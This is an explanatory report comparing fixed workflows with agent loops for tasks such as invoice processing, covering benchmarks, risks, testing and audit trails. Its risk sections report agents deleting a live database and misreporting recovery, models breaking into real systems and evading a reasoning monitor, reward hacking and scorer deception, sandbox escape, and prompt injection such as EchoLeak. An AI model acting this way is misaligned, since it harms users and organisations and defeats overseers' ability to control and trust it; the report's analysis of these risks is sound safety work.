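A loop can also be more thorough than a workflow, though it is hard to tell whether it is more accurate. In *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction*, Zhang, Chen and Feng (2026) asked systems to list the datasets mentioned in up to 50 machine-learning papers. A fixed workflow recorded 158 datasets, while two agents that could judge their own output and retry a poor step recorded 165 and 168. The researchers had no answer key, so some of the extra records may be wrong, and the agents missed 20 or more datasets that the workflow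 recorded. They ran each system once, on a model with only 7 billion parameters. The agents still followed a fixed overall plan, and the researchers had not finished testing a version that chose its tools freely.

The tariff-classification workflow was not tested against an agent on the same task. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* reports that the workflow, using the model Qwen3.6-plus, chose the right six-digit customs code for 64.2% of 632 products from an online marketplace. The best agent or model in an earlier study of the same products scored 46.8%, but that study required all ten digits, which is harder, so the two percentages cannot be compared.

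The six-digit score may be too low, because some of the marketplace's codes appear to be wrong. The developers asked a language model, and then a customs expert, to review the 226 products on which the workflow and the marketplace disagreed. The reviewers thought the rules better supported the workflow's code in 96 cases, and that the data were faulty in another 13. The developers put the corrected accuracy at about 85.8%, but crediting the workflow with those 109 cases gives 81.5%. They did not review the products on which the two agreed, so the correction could only raise the score.

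The error analysis shows one drawback of fixing the order of steps. The workflow retrieves about 40 candidate categories and narrows them in stages. In 54 of the 158 cases where it got the first four digits wrong, it had failed to retrieve the right category or had discarded it. Later stages had no way to search again. An agent loop could have searched again, though nobody has tested whether it would have detected the need to.

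### Agentless and the move to loops in coding

The best-known early example of a fixed workflow outperforming agents comes from programming. In 2024, Xia, Deng and colleagues released Agentless, which repaired bugs in three set stages: locating the faulty code, writing several possible patches, and using tests to choose one. On a benchmark of 300 bug reports from open-source Python projects, it fixed 32% at about $0.70 each. The open-source agents of the time fixed fewer.

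Coding systems have since moved mostly to agent loops. In products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both from 2025, the model reads files, edits them, runs the tests and decides what to try next. In Mehta's experiment, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, working in a loop, fixed the bug in 65% of runs. Mehta used different bug reports and a much newer model than Agentless did, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the loop. But the 65% figure does make the 2024 result a poor guide to what loops can do now.

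Coding also suits loops unusually well. A failed test shows at once that the model's last change did not work, and a programmer can discard a bad patch before it does harm. The invoice system gets no such signal when it pays a credit note, and a payment is harder to reverse.

### Mostly planned inputs

Winning these comparisons shows that a workflow handles the kind of work its builders had in mind. Kumar and colleagues tuned each workflow on practice cases from the same collection as the test cases, and Hao and colleagues did much the same with past requests. Both teams kept the test cases separate, which prevents a system from scoring well by memorising answers, but the test cases were still new examples of a familiar kind.

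In a further experiment, Kumar and colleagues asked a strong coding model to write workflows automatically. For three tasks it produced ordinary Python programs that never called a language model. These programs used text patterns to pull the facts out of each question and then searched for a solution. One scored 0.97 on planning trips, where the hand-built workflow had scored 0.21 and the loop 0.16. Another got every basketball case right. The researchers call this "reward hacking" because the programs bypassed the tools a designer would have wanted them to use. The programs worked because the benchmark's questions are regular enough for text patterns to match, and they would probably fail if a traveller described the same trip in a rambling email. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle novel inputs.

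The office experiments had similar limits. The laboratory portal's layout did not change during the study, and Schulz and colleagues say they could not fully test the claim that agents adapt better to new screens. Průcha and colleagues' moving form did not really test adaptability, because the movement was the point of the exercise and the developer knew about it. A script can handle the movement by finding each field by its label instead of its position. If the website had renamed a field or added a compulsory one, the input would have been new to the script.

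These experiments therefore measure the workflow's lead on planned inputs, as used in the break-even formula, but barely measure the loop's lead on novel ones.

The nearest exception is a further test by Hao and colleagues. They replaced all the tools in the finance workflow with others that had similar functions, then tried the workflow on 280 requests that needed the new tools.

| Average score, finance requests | Workflow | Loop |
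|---|---|---|
| Tools used while building the workflow | 0.735 | 0.611 |
| Replacement tools | 0.675 | 0.605 |

The workflow kept its lead after the tools changed, but the lead shrank from 0.124 to 0.070 because the workflow's score fell while the loop's barely did. The workflow still worked because its code fixed only when to use a tool, and a model chose which one. A workflow that named its tools in code would have stopped working. The change was also mild, since each new tool did much the same job as an old one. The planned steps therefore still made sense, and the test included no requests that needed different steps.

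The choice of model probably matters more for loops than for workflows. When Hao and colleagues ran the finance requests on three models, the workflow scored between 0.72 and 0.73, while the loop scored between 0.39 and 0.61. A model in a loop has to manage the whole job rather than a single step, which may help explain why small and old models did badly in loops: GPT-4o-mini in this study, Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite in the laboratory portal and Claude Sonnet 4 in the office exercises. Current models might narrow or reverse the gap on planned inputs, but none of these teams tested the strongest models of late 2026.

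### Games with no instructions

Those models have taken *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a test made up entirely of unfamiliar situations. It consists of small games on a grid, without instructions, so the player has to work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games use no language and require no outside knowledge. According to *Schema* (2026), the test has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55, and each new level recombines what the player has learned in earlier ones.

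The score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number people needed when they first played the game. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline keeps only a quarter of the credit for that level. A system that tries everything until something works therefore scores very low.

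When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the best AI systems scored below 1%. By late October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on one of the hidden sets under standard conditions and 99.9% with an adapter designed by OpenAI. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It did this by writing down each game's rules in its own shorthand as it discovered them. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 97% or higher.

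The difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the program that runs the model in its loop. Under the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. According to ARC Prize, the adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already shown how much this matters with an earlier model. The same model can therefore look mediocre or nearly perfect depending on its harness, which is another reason to interpret the office experiments cautiously. Průcha and colleagues' agent froze partway through a form it was filling in correctly, and the cause may have been its harness more than its model.

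These scores weaken one defence of fixed workflows, that novel inputs cause agent loops just as much trouble. A conventional fixed workflow could not play these games because its designer would have to know the steps before anyone had seen the rules, whereas a strong model in a loop learns the rules as it plays. It would be surprising if none of that ability carried over to a redesigned form or an unusual invoice.

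But office work differs from the games in ways that matter for reliability. According to R&D World, ARC Prize itself cautions that the games are bounded and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a model can try something and rely on the result. A customer or supplier may respond differently each time. An exploratory payment also spends real money, whereas a wasted move in a game only lowers the score a little. And a wrong payment can go unnoticed for weeks, while a game shows that the player has succeeded by moving on to the next level.

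Office inputs are also often novel because a fact is missing, and exploring the screen may not reveal it. A credit note that looks like an invoice is hard to recognise without the earlier invoice or some knowledge of how suppliers handle returns. The games exclude language and outside knowledge by design, so they don't test this kind of problem. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which uses tasks from real occupations, is closer to office work, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for this model, according to EconoTimes (2026).

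Cost is a further obstacle. GPT-6 Astra's run with the adapter cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, and the standard run cost more. Průcha and colleagues' agent processed four invoices for 28 cents. The cheaper models that a company might use for such work do badly on the games. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. Specialised systems can do much better on modest hardware. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of a separate contest, in which entries had to run offline, scored 72.56%. But that system was built for these games, and a company would need one that could read its post.

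## What risks come from the agent loop itself?

The experiments compared the accuracy, speed and cost of the two designs. Many people who prefer fixed workflows worry instead that an agent loop will do something much worse than misread an invoice, such as wipe a database. Some agents have done such things, but the cause may be the model, its permissions or the control flow.

Changing the loop, the permissions or the model one at a time helps to show which of them a risk comes from. A risk comes from the loop if a fixed workflow with the same model and permissions would not have it, from the permissions if taking some away would remove the risk from either design, and from the model if the risk grows or shrinks a great deal when another model runs in the same loop. Some risks meet more than one of these tests.

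### Actions that nobody needed

The invoice workflow looks up orders in the purchasing database. Its account may well be able to delete orders too, because nobody set up a read-only one. This makes little difference in the fixed workflow, since none of its code deletes anything. But in an agent loop with a general tool for sending database commands, the model could write a delete command on any turn, even though the job never requires one. A fixed workflow loses this advantage if one of its steps runs whatever code a model has written.

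The best-known case of this kind involved Replit's coding agent, which builds and edits software at a user's request. In July 2025, while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission, according to the archived news report *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (AI Incident Database, 2025). After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself.

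The freeze did not stop the database from accepting the command, so in practice it was only a request to the model. An ordinary script for publishing new versions of the software would have needed much the same access and could also have wiped the database, but only if a programmer had written a command to do so, which a reviewer could have found before it ran. The deletion therefore passes the test for a loop risk. It is also a permissions risk by the same report's test, because an agent that cannot reach live data cannot delete it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

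When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked over empty query results. This reply is poor evidence of the cause, because the model was writing a plausible explanation on request, as it had written a plausible statement about the backups.

A loop can also find access that nobody knew it had. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a machine on a fictional network and, as Anthropic had explained in July, prescribed no method. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded its user data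 and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software, then used login details from one of the 15 systems that installed the package to get into a security company's database.

A fixed workflow on the same machine would have had the same open connection but would never have used it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if its testing partner had isolated the environments as intended. That is probably right, but people tend to discover this kind of mistake only when something exploits it. IMDA's distinction between what a system can do and how freely it decides is most useful when the designers know what the system can do, and a loop that tries one approach after another may use access they didn't know it had.

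Nobody knows how often agents cause serious damage. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection of 3,607 incidents that users described online, classes 622 (17.2%) as destructive and 121 (3.4%) as severe, meaning that the harm was critical or irreversible. A language model assigned the labels, nobody verified the reports, and the collection does not count the runs in which nothing went wrong. People also post about disasters more readily than about uneventful runs. Rare disasters still matter, so Rabanser and colleagues keep the severity of violations out of their overall reliability score, because averaging would hide a 1% chance of catastrophe.

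### Outside text that changes the steps

A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text, so it can treat sentences in an email, web page or invoice as instructions even though a stranger wrote them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* describes a user asking an assistant to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. An agent loop with access to the inbox, a booking tool and other tools searches for Bob's message. If the search also returns a hostile email, its text could make the agent forward the inbox to an attacker, book a different property or transfer money.

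The paper's alternative is a fixed workflow that runs whenever an email arrives. One model call decides whether the email recommends somewhere to stay, and another extracts the place, the dates and the link. If the link leads to a booking site on a trusted list, code displays a booking button, and nothing more happens until the user clicks it. At worst, a hostile email can make the button appear when it should not. The model may still extract the wrong dates.

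The workflow is safer partly because it has no tool for transferring money or forwarding mail. An agent loop whose only tool displayed a booking button would be nearly as safe.

The two invoice systems make a fairer comparison because both can pay and both read documents from outside the company. A sentence buried in a PDF might make the classify step label another kind of document as an invoice, or make the extract step return a false amount. The match and pay steps would still run as planned on the corrupted data. In the agent loop, the same sentence could lead the model to skip the matching, search the mailbox for something unrelated or write to other suppliers. With equal permissions, the loop therefore lets an attacker influence more of what the system does.

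The difference is slightly less clear when a workflow has a routing step, because the text then affects which path the workflow takes. A customer who uses the right words might get a complaint handled as a refund. But the text can only lead to a branch that a programmer has already written.

Some defences for agent loops choose the permitted tools from the user's request, before the model has read anything untrusted. This excludes tools that are clearly irrelevant to the task. However, *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* points out that the choice comes too early. If an email links to a shared document with the booking details, the agent may not have permission to open it. Fixing the tools in advance therefore has the same weakness as fixing the steps of a workflow, because someone has to foresee what the task will need.

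### EchoLeak, a leak without a loop

Prompt injection can do harm without an agent loop. In 2025 the company Aim Security described EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a user's emails to answer questions. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an attacker only had to send an employee a carefully worded email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a topic in the email, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its instructions to send private information to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously.

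According to United Nations University, the attack exploited Copilot's retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which a program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. The user had to ask only one question for the attack to work. A fixed workflow that only fetches documents, calls a model once and displays the reply could have had the same flaw.

Willison's (2025) blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* attributes the leak to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. All three are permissions, and by this account removing any one of them would prevent the theft in either an agent loop or a fixed workflow.

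A company can easily add the missing capability to a fixed workflow by accident. The invoice company might add a fifth step in which a model drafts a reply to the supplier, with the company's order history in the prompt to make the reply specific, and code sends the draft. The five steps would always run in the same order, but instructions in an invoice could now lead the model to include a competitor's prices in the reply. Many of the n8n templates that Tang and colleagues analysed also let a model's output reach the outside world unchecked, though not all of those handle private data. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend least privilege, giving each part of a system only the access it needs, and this advice applies equally to fixed workflows and agent loops.

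### Errors over thirty steps

Another common objection to agent loops is that small errors accumulate over a long run. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and every step has to succeed, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, a 30-step run succeeds about 55% of the time.

In an agent loop, the model receives the result of each action, so it can sometimes notice and repair a mistake. If it repairs 80% of its errors, the chance of an unrepaired error falls from 2% to 0.4% per step. The 30-step run then succeeds with probability 0.996³⁰, or about 89%.

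| Steps | No errors repaired | 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 81.7% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 54.5% | 88.7% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 67.0% |

The formula applies to any chain of steps, whether a programmer or a model chose their order. A fixed chain of four unchecked model calls is only about 92% accurate, and it cannot repair a mistake. It is protected mainly by being short. The invoice workflow calls a model only twice, so its accuracy is 96.0%. An agent that took ten turns over the same invoice and repaired 80% of its errors would be about as accurate, at 96.1%. As a rough rule, a loop that leaves one error in five unrepaired can take five times as many steps as an unchecked chain before it becomes less accurate.

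These figures are correct only if errors are independent, meaning that each step has a 98% chance of success whatever happened in the steps before it. Real errors tend to cluster, because a badly scanned document, for example, is hard to read at every step. With 98% success per step, the success rate for 30-step runs could be anywhere from 40%, if no run contained more than one error, to 98%, if all the errors fell on the same 2% of runs. The figures also depend on every unrepaired error ruining the result and on repairs introducing no new errors.

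The 80% repair rate is harder to defend than the 98%. A model that has misread a document will often misread it again when it checks its work, as GPT-5 did with the bug reports in Mehta's experiment. If only half of the errors produce a visible sign and the loop repairs 80% of those, it repairs 40% of all errors, and the 30-step run succeeds about 70% of the time.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain why the repair rate varies so much between fields. Software tests expose errors quickly, but long-range planning has no correct answer to check against, so early errors affect everything that follows. Invoices fall in between, because a payment tool will reject a malformed account number but not a payment against a credit note.

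Errors can accumulate in long runs with weak checks. The agent loop increases this risk by making runs longer, but it also reduces the risk by allowing the agent to repair errors.

### Cost and the decision to stop

The invoice workflow makes at most two model calls per document, so 10,000 documents need no more than 20,000 calls, and the company can work out its largest possible bill in advance. The bill for an agent loop depends on how many turns the model takes, and it can rise faster than the number of turns because each request usually includes the record of everything so far. If every turn adds the same amount of text and the program doesn't condense the record, a run of 10 turns sends the model 55 times that amount in total, and a run of 40 turns sends 820 times that amount, about 15 times as much as the shorter run. Costs also vary between runs of the same task, which makes budgeting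 difficult, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

A fixed workflow with the same permissions would not have this risk if its code capped any repeats. In an agent loop, a few lines of code can also limit the risk by ending a run after a set number of turns or a set amount of spending. But a badly placed cap can create a different problem. If the cap ends a run after the agent pays an invoice but before it records the payment, the next run may pay again.

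A model that decides when to stop can run up a higher bill, but it can also stop too soon and report a half-finished job as complete. A fixed workflow has a cruder version of this fault, because it stops after its last step whether or not the job is done, as R1 did when it ran out of rules.

A loop can also run for too long because, unlike a chain, it has no fixed last step. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, could not, and went on to break into outside systems. The tests were supposed to be closed exercises, so perhaps nobody expected a model to need a way out. A loop needs a way to stop when its task turns out to be impossible or improper, as well as when it succeeds.

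### Auditing runs that differ

A fixed workflow's code sets the order of the steps, so an auditor only has to check the outputs. An agent loop may take a different sequence of steps each time, so the auditor has to examine the runs themselves. According to Rabanser and colleagues, this variation complicates compliance checks and changes the ways an agent can fail.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how laborious this can become. The company first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of test runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. In August, staff came across these while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An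 automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found no other case as serious.

Auditors cannot rely on an agent's own account of its reasons. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was working in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic tested a monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness in the model's written reasoning, and found that it would have missed this incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nobody real was at risk. Newer monitors that can block a run in progress reliably caught the behaviour.

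This risk comes from the loop almost by definition. Removing an agent's permissions makes its runs less dangerous, but an auditor still has to find out what happened in each one.

### Cheating to finish the task

Researchers call it reward hacking, or cheating, when a system scores well without doing the job. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

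| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

All of these models worked as agents on the same scenarios, yet one cheated almost 80 times as often as another, so most of the difference must come from the model rather than the loop. The exact order is uncertain, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but that range is much too narrow to close the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The newest models are not always the best behaved, and a low cheating rate does not guarantee resistance to prompt injection. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models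 were among the strongest on Gray Swan's injection test, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took the first seven places on cheating.

Other testers also trace cheating to the model. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, the researchers found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and they suspect that training methods are the cause. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Those rates may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

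It is harder to tell whether a model in a fixed workflow would cheat too. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, the agent had to free up space in a shared store of software components. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A fixed clean-up script that removed the largest files would have deleted the same one, but anyone could have read its rule. A model call limited to suggesting deletions for a person to approve could not have deleted anything itself.

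A model can also cheat within a single step, without an agent loop. In Usman's experiment, some models invented a customer's mood to complete a form, which satisfied the format check without doing the job. An evaluator-optimizer workflow is especially vulnerable because it repeats a model call until a result passes a test, and it will accept any result that passes, including one the model produced by gaming the test.

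*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) suggests how this could get worse. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents using six leading models could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record had any entries. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting a cheat did not undo its influence, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Vaid studied groups of agents, not fixed workflows, but a workflow that puts rejected drafts into the next prompt also shows the model earlier cheats, so the same effect seems possible there.

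An agent running in a loop can look for ways around an obstacle, which a single step cannot do. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. The limits on permissions failed in this case, so a company that relies on narrow permissions to make a loop safe needs limits that hold up against a capable model that keeps trying.

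### Loop, permissions or model?

| Risk | Would a fixed workflow with the same model and permissions share it? | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Using access that the job never required | No, unless a step runs code that a model has written | Loop and permissions |
| Outside text that adds or skips steps | No, though it may select a prepared branch | Loop |
| Outside text that corrupts a value | Yes | Model |
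| Private data leaking through a reply | Yes | Permissions |
| Errors that accumulate over many steps | Yes, over a chain of the same length | Length of the run and weak checks |
| Cost with no upper limit | Only if its code has uncapped repeats | Loop |
| A different sequence of actions on each run | No | Loop |
| Cheating within a step's output | Yes | Model |
| Cheating by finding another route to the goal | No | Model and loop |

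The risks of the agent loop all arise because the model decides what happens next. Their size depends heavily on the rest of the system. An agent that can only read a public website can't do much harm whatever steps it takes, but one that can pay suppliers from a company's bank account can do a great deal, especially if it runs on a model that cheats in half its tasks.

A fixed workflow that can pay suppliers is still dangerous, because it can pay the right supplier the wrong amount while following its planned steps. A company can also reduce the agent loop's added danger without fixing every step. For example, the payment tool can refuse any invoice that does not match an order, even if the model skips the comparison or follows malicious instructions in a PDF.

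## How can unplanned inputs be caught, in testing and in use?

To catch unplanned documents before they cause a wrong payment, a company can test its system before launch, then check each case as it arrives. Fixed workflows are easier to test than agent loops because they have fewer paths, though this helps less than it might seem.

### Four paths, any number of invoices

A path is one route through a program from its first step to its last. The invoice workflow has four paths. Three send the document to a clerk, because it is not an invoice, a field is missing or malformed, or the details do not match the order. The fourth ends in payment. Four well-chosen test documents can therefore exercise every path. Ten yes-or-no branches in a row make up to 1,024 paths, which a computer can still test. An agent loop that calls one of five tools on each of ten turns can make 5¹⁰ different sequences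 of calls, nearly ten million, before counting differences in the inputs to each tool.

But tests can cover every path and still miss some kinds of input. The credit note that looks like an invoice takes the fourth path, as a genuine invoice does. One genuine invoice is therefore enough to cover that path, even if no test includes a credit note.

SQLite, a small database program built into many other programs, is unusually thoroughly tested. Its developers have written about 590 times as much test code as program code, and their tests exercise every branch in the program's core in both directions. Fuzzers, which automatically generate huge numbers of strange inputs, still found crashes and a few wrong answers. Manuel Rigger later built fuzzers specifically to find wrong answers, and they found many, mostly in obscure conversions between data types. The developers now spend most of their testing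 time on fuzzing and run about 500 million cases a day.

They also see a tension between the two methods. Full branch coverage discourages programmers from adding guards against situations that should never arise, because no ordinary test can reach those guards. But the program may need them to handle a strange input.

SQLite's developers, unlike most workflow builders, can also send the same query to PostgreSQL, MySQL and other databases and compare the answers. The invoice company has no second system that reliably interprets its documents, so somebody has to work out the right result for every test document by hand.

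### Right once, wrong the second time

*ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026) measured how much a single successful test can miss. It tested data pipelines, which are programs that regularly use new records to update a table, such as one of daily revenue. Language models wrote the pipelines, but the pipelines themselves were ordinary code with fixed steps.

Eleven models from eight organisations attempted 40 tasks five times each. A model could run its program against a simple one-off test and had up to three turns to get it to pass. Models were told that the program would run once for each batch of new records, but not that records might arrive late or twice. Engineers are expected to know that this often happens in real systems.

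Kothari then ran the finished programs on the same records, but with some arriving late, out of order or twice. In other runs the program crashed partway through a batch and started again, or received a bulk delivery of old records. The correct final table was the same in every case, so any program that ended with a different one was wrong.

| Model | Passed the one-off test | Then failed silently |
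|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 100.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 99.5% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.0% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 100.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 99.5% | 50.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 98.9% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.9% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B (Google) | 99.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (Alibaba) | 99.2% | 73.7% |
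| Codestral (Mistral) | 86.0% | 79.2% |

The last column gives the share of passing programs that produced a wrong table in at least one condition without raising an error, leaving out programs that crashed. The order in the middle of the table is uncertain, but when Kothari repeated all eleven experiments, the rates changed by at most 5.9 percentage points. One person wrote all 40 tasks to expose timing problems, so the rates do not estimate how many company pipelines are wrong. They do show that the one-off test barely distinguished the best of these programs from the worst.

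One faulty program copied each new sale into a history table unless the table already contained it. It correctly ignored sales that arrived again in a later batch. But when the same sale appeared twice in one batch, neither copy was in the table yet, so the program added both and overstated revenue by 59%. The same line of code ran in both cases, so a count of tested lines or branches would not have revealed the problem. An invoice workflow that looks for duplicates only in its payment records could fail the same way if a supplier attached one invoice twice to an email.

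Kothari also added a paragraph to the prompt warning of late, repeated and out-of-order data. With the warning, neither Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol produced any silent failures, although 40 tasks are too few to rule out a rate of several percent. Sonnet 5's silent failures fell from 48.2% to 10.5%, but its crashes rose from 9.0% to 37.0%, so its combined failure rate fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%. The model had mostly responded by requiring each record's identifier to be unique, so the database rejected a repeated record and stopped the program. A crash is still much better than a silent failure for anyone who relies on the revenue figures, because somebody will notice it the same day.

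Four working data engineers wrote pipelines for five of the tasks from the same prompt. They did worst on late and out-of-order records, while the models' errors were mostly on repeated ones. The sample is tiny and the engineers were unpaid, but the results suggest that people and models may miss different things, which is a reason to have each check the other's work.

The method could carry over to invoices. A tester can take a document with a known correct outcome and change something that should not matter, such as the layout, the scan quality or the time of arrival. If the outcome changes, the tester has found a fault in the workflow without having to work out a new correct answer. This only finds sensitivity to changes the tester thought to make. It would not have produced the credit note, whose small print changes the correct outcome.

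### What an audit trail records

An audit trail is a record of what a system did in each case. In a fixed workflow, it can list every step that ran, its inputs and outputs, and the condition in the code that determined which branch the case took. For example, a document reached the payment step because the supplier and the amount matched an order. In an agent loop, the trail lists the model's tool requests and their results, often with the model's own unreliable account of its reasons.

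Malik (2026), in *Progressive Crystallization*, compares agent runs with fixed procedures in a system that Microsoft uses to deal with faults in its Azure cloud network. Both leave a full record, but Malik puts reproducibility at about 50% for agent runs, about 90% for fixed procedures with some model steps, and 100% for fixed code without model calls. An auditor tracing an error can therefore replay a fixed procedure more dependably.

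Neither kind of trail shows that the result was right. For the credit note, the workflow's trail would contain the label "invoice", an amount of £1,200, a matching order and a completed payment. Each entry would accurately record what the system did, so an auditor who checked only that the steps ran in order would find no fault. The trail also contains no dependable account of why the model returned that label. The auditor has to open the PDF to find the mistake, so the company should keep the source document with the trail.

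For agent loops, the record of a run can at least reveal when it succeeded despite faulty steps. Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, propose checking each tool request in a run as well as the final result. A request passes if the tool exists, its arguments have the right format, any action that must come first has happened, and any value it refers to exists. A prefix is the first few steps of a run, and it is executable if every request in it passes. A run's score depends on how far it gets before its first invalid request.

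The researchers ran four agent designs with three models on 564 tasks. When Llama-4 Maverick wrote a plan and followed it without a prior check, it completed 148 of 200 tasks on one benchmark, but 138 of those successes came after at least one invalid request. With GPT-5.4, the same design completed 94% of the tasks on that benchmark, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid requests. When a second model call checked GPT-5.4's plan before the agent acted, that share rose to 94%, and the completion rate stayed at 94%.

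That benefit did not appear consistently in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In one follow-up comparison there, checking the plan raised the share of clean runs by 0.6 percentage points, too small a difference to detect, and added about 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a plan may go out of date as the customer replies.

An invalid request may do no harm if the tool rejects it, but a run that succeeds after several rejected requests is worth reviewing before the agent is given more authority. The check can also operate during use, where an invalid request could pause the agent and bring in a person. *When to Intervene?* (2026) advises against doing this every time, because agents correct a substantial share of their own errors, with a median of two steps to recover. Waiting two steps is reasonable when an agent is searching a database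 but unwise when it is about to pay someone.

A fixed workflow already does much of this, because its code puts the match before the payment. The credit note would pass the check in either design, because the order exists, the request is well formed and the match has taken place. Rezaeian and colleagues say that an executable run may still be wrong or unsafe.

### Referring 240 invoices to a clerk

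No set of tests will contain every kind of document, so the company also needs a way to catch new kinds as they arrive. The simplest response to a suspicious document is for the system to abstain and refer the case to a person.

In the earlier example, 300 of the 10,000 invoices were novel. Suppose the company adds a check that recognises 80% of novel invoices and refers them to a clerk, who handles them all correctly. The clerk receives 240 invoices, and the workflow still gets 95% of the remaining 60 wrong. That is 57 errors, so total errors fall from 382 to 154.

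| Design | Errors on planned invoices | Errors on novel invoices | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 97 | 285 | 382 |
| Fixed workflow with the check | 97 | 57 | 154 |
| Agent loop | 291 | 90 | 381 |
| Agent loop with the check | 291 | 18 | 309 |

The same check removes 228 errors from the workflow but only 72 from the agent loop, because most of the loop's errors occur on planned invoices, which the check lets through. If both designs have the check, they make the same number of errors when about 13% of invoices are novel, up from 3% without it. A workflow whose check catches more than about 68% of novel invoices makes fewer errors than an agent loop without a check, whatever the mix of invoices.

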